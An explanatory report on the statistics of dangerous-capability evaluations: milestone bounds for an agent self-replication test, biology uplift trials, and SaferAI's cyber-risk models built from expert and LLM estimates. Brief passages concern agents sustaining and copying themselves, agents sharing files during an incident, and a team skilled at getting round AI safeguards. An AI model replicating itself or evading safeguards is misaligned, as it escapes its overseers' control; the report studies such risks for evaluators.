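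Phuong's team used uniform priors in the milestone method, which tends to give low estimates even without this problem. "Implement paper", one of their tests of whether an agent could sustain and copy itself, had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. The team reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in a single run. With the same kind of prior, 40 failures on the undivided task would give an upper bound of 8.6%, more than 200 times as high.

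Their bound is the 97.5% point of the updated beliefs, whereas the one-in-16,600 figure in the table is an upper limit on how often the procedure would wrongly clear a dangerous agent. The two measure different things, so neither is a correction of the other. Splitting the task greatly lowers both.

### What a failed attempt erases

All these bounds describe a single complete run. In an October 2026 preprint, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extend them to a campaign of many attempts. They model the task as a chain of k milestones, grouped into segments. The agent attempts the milestones in order, and each failure returns it to the start of its current segment. A chain with one segment has "full reset", because any failure returns the agent to the beginning. If every milestone is its own segment, the chain has "full retention", because the agent keeps every milestone it has completed.

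An intruder whom defenders lock out may have to start again, but one who has stolen a password may still have it after the next step fails. Laboratory work often falls in between, because a worker who loses a batch may have to restart from the last stored sample.

The attempt budget, B, counts attempts at single milestones, so an end-to-end run that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts. To finish, the agent must pass all the milestones in each segment in a row. Under full reset with four milestones and ten attempts, the four consecutive successes can end at any attempt from the fourth to the tenth, so there are seven possible windows. The chance of success in any one window is at most p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, so the chance of finishing is at most seven times that product.

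With s segments, the agent needs one such series for each. The general bound is

chance of finishing within B attempts ≤ C(B − k + s, s) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from m. The next table gives the bound for four milestones, 100 attempts and a pass rate of 1% at each milestone.

| Reset rule | Possible sets of windows | Upper bound on finishing |
|---|---|---|
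| Full reset | 97 | 0.0001% |
| Progress saved after the second milestone | 4,753 | 0.005% |
| Full retention | 3,921,225 | 3.9% |

Adding the probabilities of overlapping possibilities counts some successes more than once, so the bound can be loose. The exact figure for full retention is 1.8%.

The bound also covers agents that change their strategy, remember earlier attempts or take advice from a person, provided that the real campaign meets three conditions, which the preprint calls domination conditions:

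- The agent moves only as the chain allows. It can't skip a milestone, use another route or keep progress within a segment after a failure.
- Every attempt uses one unit of the budget, though the agent may stop early.
- After any possible history, the next attempt succeeds no more often than the rate that the test measures for that milestone.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the model to the record from "Implement paper". If the ten runs at each milestone were independent, the highest plausible milestone rate is 0.088 when all four rates are equal, and the largest plausible product of the four rates is 0.00006. Under full reset, the risk stays just below 1% for 166 windows, which correspond to 169 attempts. They also searched the possible rates by computer and proved that 185 attempts are still within the limit. Under full retention, the same record supports only ten attempts.

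Ten attempts is fewer than the 40 runs in the test. With 40 attempts, the same test record would be compatible with a 47% chance of finishing if the agent kept all its progress, but with at most a 0.2% chance if it started over on each attempt.

This calculation assumes that the milestones are the only route and that the three conditions hold, so it is not a finding about the Gemini models. Phuong's team made no claim about campaigns of attempts.

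The preprint also varies the number of failures and milestones. The figures below are the largest attempt budgets for which the method can certify a risk of at most 1% with 97.5% confidence.

| Record | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 failures at each of 4 milestones | 15 | 6 |
| 10 failures at each of 4 milestones | 169 | 10 |
| 20 failures at each of 4 milestones | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 failures at each of 4 milestones | 37,061 | 37 |
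| 10 failures at each of 3 milestones | 8 | 4 |
| 10 failures at each of 6 milestones | 222,455 | 31 |

The last two rows differ partly because six milestones with ten failures each make 60 failures instead of 30. But 60 failures spread over only three milestones would certify just 49 attempts under full reset. Dividing the same task into six milestones instead would raise the certified budget more than 4,000-fold. Each attempt would cover a smaller piece of work, but that difference is far too small to explain the increase.

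The reset rule also affects which milestones are worth testing. Suppose the first three milestones form one segment, the fourth stands alone, and the agent passes each 1% of the time. It needs about 100 attempts on average to pass the single milestone, but about a million to pass the segment of three. If it is allowed 10,000 attempts, it is nearly certain to pass the single milestone once it gets that far, so failures there provide little reassurance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risk becomes very small, testing is most efficient when almost none of the runs go to such a milestone and the rest are divided equally among the others.

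The method can also require an impractical number of runs. For four milestones, a million attempts and a risk limit of one in 10,000, it needs about 1,200 failed runs under full reset and 16 million under full retention. An evaluator who can't justify full reset may therefore have no practical way to certify a large number of attempts.

Assuming full retention is the cautious choice within the model, since saving more progress can only help the agent. But it doesn't account for shortcuts or for an agent that improves with practice. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in the Hugging Face incident shared messages and files, so one agent's failure doesn't necessarily erase the group's progress.

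If agents share what they learn, the condition on success rates could also fail. That condition depends on the transport assumption, which the test does not check. If agents that had learned from earlier failures passed each milestone twice as often as in the test, the risk bound would be 16 times as high, and the number of attempts certified under full reset would fall from 169 to 13.

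## Measuring help to human users by stage or on the whole task

When an AI system helps a person instead of acting by itself, the evaluator has to estimate the person's success rate with the system and without it. Splitting the task can distort either rate, as well as the comparison between them.

### How an uplift trial works

The standard method is an uplift trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the misuser they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups, one with access to the AI system and one without. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and normally the internet, since an attacker without AI would have that too. Random assignment should make the groups similar in ability and experience, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the system caused it. If 10% of people succeed without the system and 15% succeed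 with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

Before the trial, the researchers choose an endpoint, the result they will use to compare the groups. A whole-task endpoint counts the people who finish the whole task. A stage endpoint counts or scores success on one stage, so the researchers need a rule for combining stage results before they can draw a conclusion about the whole task.

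### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results both by stage and on the whole task. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus. They gave 77 participants the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

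Participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory technique. For each task, they received a goal and had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Some of the counts below are calculated from the ratios and differences in the paper.

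| Endpoint | Internet only (of 76) | With AI (of 77) | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (preliminary) | 59 | 63 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 42 | 53 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 14 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 9 | 14 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 5 | 8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
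| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. So few people finished that two more in the AI group would have raised the ratio of their completion rates from 0.79 to 1.18.

Because of the low numbers, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. (The main endpoint has the same upper limit by coincidence.) They had not planned this analysis before the trial.

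### Compounding the gain over three tasks

An analyst might estimate the ratio for the whole sequence by applying the typical-task ratio once for each core task, which gives 1.42³, or 2.9 (2.7 with the rounded figure of 1.4). Cubing the ends of the interval gives a range from 0.41 to 18. The last column of the table below is based on the earlier hypothetical case, in which expected damage without AI is $10 million a year, and on the assumption that AI changes only the chance of success.

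| How the analyst gets a ratio for the core sequence | Ratio | 95% interval | Expected damage per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the people who finished | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | $7.9 million |
| Use the researchers' own model of the sequence | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | $13 million |
| Multiply the three measured task ratios | 1.62 | Not calculated | $16 million |
| Cube the typical-task ratio | 2.9 | 0.41 to 18 | $29 million |

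All four ratios come from the same trial, yet they range from a one-fifth fall in expected damage to nearly a threefold rise.

The top of the cubed range is impossible, because eighteen times the 6.6% of people who finished without AI is 118%. More than half the internet group passed the cell culture task, so even perfect help could not have multiplied the pass rate for that task by more than 1.8. Cubing the ends of the interval also assumes that the true ratio is the same for every task. If the ratios varied independently, the range would be roughly 0.9 to 8.

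The model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, slightly below its estimate for a single typical task. It uses separate effects for the three tasks, including cloning, where the AI group did slightly worse. It also allows participants to differ in skill. Skilled people are likely to pass several tasks with or without help, which is probably another reason why the gains don't fully multiply across tasks.

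Of these figures, only the measured 0.79 comes directly from counting people who passed everything. It supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not multiply such novices' success on these tasks by much more than 2.6. It doesn't show that AI made no difference, let alone that it lowered their success. The 1.42 is reasonable evidence that the models helped a little on an average laboratory task, but cubing it doesn't give a valid figure for the whole workflow.

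### Why the task ratios don't multiply

The chain rule gives the right answer if each ratio after the first is conditional, meaning it counts only people who passed the earlier tasks. If cloning is taken first, the AI group's success rate was 0.85 times the internet group's. Of the people who passed cloning, 4 of 12 in the AI group and 5 of 14 in the internet group also passed the other two core tasks, a ratio of 0.93. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.93 gives 0.79, the measured ratio for passing all three core tasks.

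Multiplying the three separate task ratios fails mainly because it ignores whether the same people passed all three tasks. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at virus production, compared with 9 in the internet group. But 10 of those 14 had not passed cloning, compared with 4 of the 9. The AI group's extra successes in virus production therefore did not add to its whole-task successes.

Multiplying the separate ratios also counts cell culture twice. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the virus-production rate already includes it. Leaving out the cell-culture ratio lowers the product from 1.62 to 1.30.

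Random assignment doesn't protect conditional ratios, because the people who reach a later stage with AI may differ from those who reach it without AI. Suppose half the people in each group are strong and half are weak. Without AI, only the strong pass the first stage, while with AI everyone does. At the second stage AI makes no difference, and the strong pass 80% of the time and the weak 20%. The second-stage success rate is then 80% without AI and 50% with it, because AI has let weaker people through. The ratio of 0.625 makes AI look harmful at a stage where it has no effect. Multiplying it by the first-stage ratio of 2 still gives the correct whole-task ratio of 1.25, so the conditional ratio is useful for calculating the whole-task effect but doesn't measure how much AI helps at the second stage.

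Researchers can avoid this selection effect by randomising people separately at each stage, with everyone starting from the same prepared state. But they then have to assume that people would do as well with materials they had made themselves. Hong and colleagues also supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants didn't have to use what they had built in the cloning task. Even the main endpoint therefore counts people who passed three separate tasks, not people who carried one product through all three. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against concluding that participants could complete a real project.

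### Five written stages and a correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early uplift trial that scored each stage but not the whole task. It tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

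Every participant wrote an answer for each of five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, without knowing which ones had AI help. Dividing the task into stages made it possible to write a marking scheme with correct answers, which would have been hard for an open-ended plan. Each question concerned a different biological agent and process, so that no participant would learn how to make a complete weapon. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that the five answers never formed one plan, and the trial had no whole-task endpoint.

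Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, though that result depended on how it handled multiple comparisons.

If a researcher runs ten independent tests and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten must meet a 0.5% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but a real effect has to be larger to count as significant. The required z-score, which is the gap between the groups divided by its standard error, rises from 1.96 to 2.81.

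Testing accuracy at five stages with two kinds of participant takes ten tests. OpenAI also tested completeness, innovation, time and difficulty, which would bring the total to 50 tests and raise the required score to 3.29. Its description of the method doesn't give the number of tests it corrected for. These scores are for two-sided tests, but OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. For one-sided tests, the required score rises from 1.64 for a single test to 2.58 for ten.

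Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the correction was inappropriate. Researchers use it to guard against searching many unrelated results for one that looks interesting. Here the obvious question was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and a single test on the combined scores would have answered it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that such a test would have been significant without the correction. It also wrote that missing a real danger can be worse than a false alarm, which standard significance tests don't take into account.

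The correction can make a real improvement hard to detect. Suppose AI improves each of five stage scores by 1.2 standard errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one stage reaches the corrected threshold of 2.81 is about 24%. The average of the five scores has an expected z-score of 1.2 × √5, or 2.7, and reaches the ordinary threshold of 1.96 about 76% of the time. Averaging helps less when the same people complete every stage, because someone who is good at one tends to be good at the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between stages, the average reaches 1.96 only about 44% of the time.

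Marcus was right about the main question, but two of his other arguments are weaker. One was that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five stages, which would happen one time in 32 if each stage were a coin toss. But the same biologists answered all five questions, so a group that was slightly stronger to begin with could have led on every stage. The other was that four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the level of concern on formulation, compared with one of 25 without it. If five of the 50 would have reached it anyway, chance alone would put four or more of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

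Even a significant rise in total accuracy would not have shown how many more people could complete the whole process. Total accuracy is a mean, so it can rise while nobody gets past the stage that stops them.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, did not correct for testing four secondary tasks, because each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill. That is a fair reason to report the tasks separately, but without a correction, there is a higher chance that one of them looks significant by luck. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group passed cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (one-sided p = 0.025). That result meets the usual 5% level but not the 1.25% that a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks would require. The study's single main endpoint needed no correction.

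### Information and laboratory work

Recent trials on written and computer-based tasks show much larger effects than OpenAI's. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than them on three.

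That whole interval lies above the 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of physical work, but the laboratory trial gives some idea of where the AI stopped helping. The AI group submitted their first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Much of the work depended on technique that people may learn more easily by watching than by reading.

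An analyst who treats "knowing what to do" as a stage and gives it an uplift of 4.16 could badly overestimate the effect on the whole task. If 90% of the people who can do the laboratory work already find the information they need, better information can raise their success rate by at most a factor of 1.11.

### RAND's whole plans

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the think tank RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had experts judge complete plans. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, with three teams in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and each of the other two also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

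Experts in biology and security scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Plans from teams with AI averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those without. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Its standard error was about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.8, so the study couldn't rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

The makeup of the teams mattered more. An additional team skilled at getting round AI safeguards had the highest score, 5.24, but it relied mainly on the scientific literature, and its plan went through a less demanding review. Two additional teams without much knowledge of biology or AI had the lowest and third-lowest scores. When teams differ this much, a comparison of four teams without AI and eight with it can detect only a large effect.

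More informatively, no plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which begins at 7. However, nobody tested whether a team could carry out its plan. Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its results when it announced that language models don't increase the risk of such an attack.

Scoring a whole plan still required a rule for combining scores. The experts scored biological and operational feasibility separately, and Mouton and colleagues took the geometric mean, the square root of the product. In one scenario, a team with AI scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, while the internet team scored 4.25 and 3.00. The geometric means are 2.37 and 3.57, a gap of 1.20, whereas simple averages would have given a gap of 0.75. The geometric mean is the better choice here because an attack needs both parts to work.

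The RAND and OpenAI studies differed in many ways besides the endpoint. OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample, different scoring and shorter individual tasks might help explain why the conclusions differed. Comparing the two results therefore can't show how much the choice of endpoint mattered.

### The cost of each endpoint

A trial that measures success on the whole task needs many participants because few people finish the task. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement with a one-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need about 74 people per group if 55.3% succeed without AI, as in cell culture, but about 1,800 per group if 6.6% do, as in the core sequence. The larger trial would be more than twenty times the size of the 2025 laboratory trial.

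Measuring the whole task is less of a disadvantage if gains compound. A 1.4-fold improvement on each of three tasks could produce a 2.7-fold improvement on the sequence, which researchers could detect with about 140 people per group. A whole-task measure is therefore least able to detect a benefit when AI helps with only some of the tasks, or when the people it helps on one task fail another.

Hong and colleagues had expected their trial to be large enough. Based on guesses about each task, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Multiplying the guesses would have given 13.0% and 31.2%, but they assumed that people who passed cell culture would be more likely to pass virus production. For the group without AI, their guess of 53% for cell culture was close to the measured 55%, but they guessed 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, and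 the results were 18% and 12%. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Smaller trials have even less chance of finding an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with ChatGPT o1 that was too small to give statistically significant results. It argues that watching people work with AI in a laboratory is useful for more than testing hypotheses. This observation can also show which stages a larger trial should measure.

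Stage endpoints use information from people who never finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the comparison group. This supports the view that AI helped people get started and get further, but the 21 results are far from independent, because a participant who reached a late step also counted at the earlier steps of that task. The first step of each task was reporting that one had started, so if AI encourages more people to begin, the AI group will tend to stay ahead for several steps even without further help.

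The measured effect of AI help can also reverse near the end of a task. In cloning, 22 people in the AI group reached the milestone of one correct or nearly correct piece of DNA, compared with 18 in the internet group. But only 12 people in the AI group finished the task, compared with 14 in the internet group. The ratio between the AI and internet groups was 1.21 at the milestone and 0.85 at the finish, though chance could explain both differences.

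In virus production, at least four people in the AI group passed the task without reaching the milestone, since ten reached it and 14 passed. The milestone measured how many cells took up the new DNA, while the final test measured how much virus the cells produced. Hong and colleagues had also lowered the passing mark for the final test before they learned who was in which group, which may have allowed people whose cells had taken up less DNA to pass. An analyst who assumed that people had to reach the milestone to pass would have concluded that AI made no difference, since ten people in each group reached it, but the final results gave a ratio of 1.54.

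## Estimating risk from expert judgements of each step

Uplift trials can measure how much AI helps student volunteers, but nobody can run one on a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. Trials also can't measure how many attackers there are or how much damage a successful attack would do. Risk modellers fill these gaps by asking specialists for estimates, which is called expert elicitation. They have to decide whether to ask for the total risk or for each part of it.

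SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, asks experts to judge each step of an attack separately. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains a separate model for each of nine types of cyberattack. The team published its numbers so that other experts could dispute them, and it advises against using them for decisions yet.

### The parts of the model

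Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying how often a harmful sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. For cyberattacks, SaferAI splits the first of these in two:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

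If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the expected damage roughly doubles, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07. Keeping the factors separate lets the modeller distinguish AI that brings in new attackers from AI that makes existing ones more successful, even when the expected damage is the same.

The team chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. It described attackers using RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale, which runs from OC1 to OC5.

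| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; infecting computers and selling the stolen logins |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
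| OC4: a leading state hacking organisation | Sabotage of a small power utility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5: a top-priority unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker with malware that rewrites itself |

The team kept scenarios that had often happened, that seemed realistic, and in which it expected AI to make a difference. Because the team selected for an expected effect of AI, the number of these scenarios in which AI raises the risk is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

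To estimate the chance of success, the modellers go through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. They include a tactic in a model only if failing at it would end the attack. If another factor already covers the tactic, they leave it out or set its success rate to 100%. Reconnaissance often gets 100%, because an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack, so the number of attempts already accounts for that failure. These rules guard against treating optional steps as necessary and counting a step twice. But if AI improves an attacker's reconnaissance, an expert has to remember to add that benefit to a later step, or it will be missing from the model.

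The modellers split a tactic into techniques only if the techniques are essential, attackers could plausibly fail at them, and AI is likely to help with some more than others. They keep the tactic whole when they don't know which methods the attacker would use, as with most state hackers. After a split, they choose a rule for combining the techniques. Suppose two techniques have independent success rates of 30% and 40%. If the attacker needs both, the tactic succeeds 12% of the time. If one is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 58% of the time. If one is enough but the attacker has time to try only one, the rate is 30% or 40%, depending on which they choose.

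Attackers often use the same tactic several times, but the model doesn't split these uses into separate steps. Experts instead give a single probability that covers every use. Suppose an intruder has to move between machines four times, with an 80% chance of success the first time and 95% each time after that, because the same trick keeps working. The combined chance is 69%. An expert who overlooked the improvement and used 80% for every move would answer 41%, and one who pictured a single move would answer 80%. SaferAI acknowledges that this question is hard and may produce worse estimates. When a model has few steps, experts can be left to do much of the decomposition in their heads.

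### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

Each risk model starts with a baseline, the risk if attackers got no real help from AI. The baseline values came from incident statistics and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Good data on the success rate of a single step are scarce because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks.

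The experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. For some factors they used Cybench, the hacking-competition benchmark, and for others BountyBench, a set of real flaws that companies had paid researchers for finding. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people rather than machines), so the experts had to guess how hacking skill would carry over to it.

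This approach needs a ranking of tasks by difficulty. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so the researchers had an AI model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings.

The model needed another rule to convert a real system's results into one difficulty level. The best system that SaferAI knew of had solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. Adding the ranks from 1 upwards gives 105 at the 14th task and 120 at the 15th, so the model treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had solved two of those and three much harder ones. The level would have been 5 if the model had counted solved tasks, or 41 if it had used the hardest solved task.

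The human experts had time to consider only five BountyBench tasks, so the team had to round down to one of them. The team describes its chosen task as ranked 13th, but the task is 16th in the team's own list, above the limit of 14. If it does rank 16th, the stated rule would have selected the next-lowest of the five tasks, ranked 3rd. The experts' estimates rose steeply with task difficulty, so choosing that task instead could noticeably change the human estimate for current AI.

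### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm. It has ten factors with five difficulty levels each, so every expert had to give 50 sets of numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and gave a second round of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after hearing from one another.

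Experts at the workshop disagreed on several points. Some expected AI to bring in new ransomware gangs. Others replied that the main barrier isn't technical, since the LockBit group had asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Estimates for moving through the victim's network varied widely, partly because an attacker can either exploit software or deceive staff, and AI might help much more with one than the other. The experts also couldn't agree whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating payment from the victim.

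The team also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. This check measures consistency and can't show accuracy, because all nine experts could be wrong together. One expert's value for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, and that expert seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every difficulty level of a factor.

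The nine models together needed thousands of estimates, so for the other scenarios SaferAI used a large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. A human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

The human experts and the LLM both estimated the small-firm scenario. The LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If one group gave probabilities 6% lower for each of six attack steps, its estimated chance of success would be 31% lower. If it also gave values 70% lower for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the product of those three would be 97% lower. In SaferAI's comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in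 total risk could be more than ten times the LLM's.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is little reason to trust their estimates, because one model generated all five and their opinions were not independent. They also sometimes predicted less risk from a stronger AI system, even though they had been told that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could.

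### What the models found

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for one depend on the values of others. The attack steps and quantities depend on benchmark scores, and the total damage depends on all of these. The team fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This gives a range of possible totals instead of a single figure.

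In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing. An AI system able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised the expected damage further and generally increased the uncertainty. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

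These results make it plausible that AI was already raising the risk from several kinds of attack, but the count of seven adds little further evidence. Human experts provided AI-assisted estimates for only one scenario, so most of the count depends on one LLM's judgement. The models also assume that attackers can use AI without any safeguards and that defenders don't improve. These assumptions raise the estimated risk, while the LLM's low estimates of quantities reduce it.

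The experts estimate the chance that an attacker passes each step given that they passed the one before, so the steps need not be independent. But the model treats the other factors as independent, so the number of attackers doesn't depend on how profitable the attack is. It also assumes that each step either succeeds or fails, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as a full success, even though the traces may make later steps harder.

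### How errors add up

Even if the structure of a model is right, multiplying more estimates makes the result less certain unless each estimate is good enough to compensate. Suppose a model has k factors with independent errors, and s is the standard deviation of each error on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent errors also add, so

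total log-error = s × √k

If s is 0.5, each factor is typically wrong by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6. The table shows the typical error in the product and how it changes if the errors are related, for example because an expert who overestimates AI on one factor tends to overestimate it on the others.

| Number of factors | Typical error, independent errors | Typical error, correlation of 0.3 | Mean divided by median, independent errors |
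|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.7-fold | 4.0-fold | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.1-fold | 12-fold | 2.7 |
| 16 | 7.4-fold | 109-fold | 7.4 |

The formula works well for quantities and small probabilities, but it exaggerates the error for steps that nearly always succeed, because a probability can't exceed 1.

If an expert's direct estimate of the total has a log-error of S, splitting it into k factors improves on it only when the log-error of each factor, s, is smaller than S/√k. For example, suppose direct estimates of ransomware damage are typically wrong by a factor of three. With ten factors, each estimate would have to be within a factor of about 1.4. That accuracy is hard to reach when estimating how many criminals would take up a new tool, but easy for anything the modeller can look up. Splitting is therefore most useful when it separates a part with good data from the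 parts without.

A model with fewer steps multiplies fewer errors, but experts must answer broader questions. Murray and colleagues contrast their method with one by Wisakanto and others, which multiplies only three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. With the same error in each factor, three factors would give a 2.4-fold error and ten a 4.9-fold error. But "harm follows" includes nearly everything that SaferAI asks about separately, so an expert will probably judge it less accurately than any single step of an attack.

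Multiplying the factors also raises the mean above the median. With eight factors and s = 0.5, the variance on the logarithmic scale is 8 × 0.5² = 2. The product has a lognormal distribution, so its mean is e^(2/2), or about 2.7, times its median. Two analysts with the same beliefs could therefore report damage of $100 million (the median) and $272 million (the mean).

Experts tend to give the value they think most likely, which is lower than both the median and the mean in a distribution with a long upper tail. In this example, multiplying the most likely values of the eight factors would give $14 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. SaferAI avoids this error by fitting a distribution to each answer before multiplying.

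The gap between mean and median also helps explain the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the risk, espionage and ransomware against large firms. SaferAI attributes these results to the LLM's judgement that late-2025 AI tools would sometimes mislead or hinder skilled attackers, and to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the eight-factor example, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing any median cuts the expected damage from $272 million to $143 million. A risk model can therefore show AI reducing the risk when the only change is that the estimator is more confident.

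The estimated risk also depends on how modellers combine the experts' answers. In each run of the simulation, SaferAI takes all the factors from one randomly chosen expert. This keeps each expert's high or low answers together and makes the overall mean the average of the experts' means. If eight experts expected $10 million of damage and the ninth expected $1 billion, the average would be $120 million, which is far from what any of them expected. In the human estimates for the ransomware scenario, the mean increase was above the middle half of the distribution. An expected loss should include rare disasters, but here it may depend heavily on one or two experts. SaferAI suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

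### Splitting a list of alternatives

The square-root formula covers random errors. Splitting a question also changes people's answers systematically, and the direction of the change depends on whether the parts are alternatives, whose probabilities add, or required steps, whose probabilities multiply.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start was due to each type of cause. One group saw a diagram with six specific types of cause and a branch for "all other problems". On average, they attributed 7.8% of failures to that branch. Another group saw the diagram with three of the six types removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing. In another test, splitting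 one branch into two made people think that type of cause was more important.

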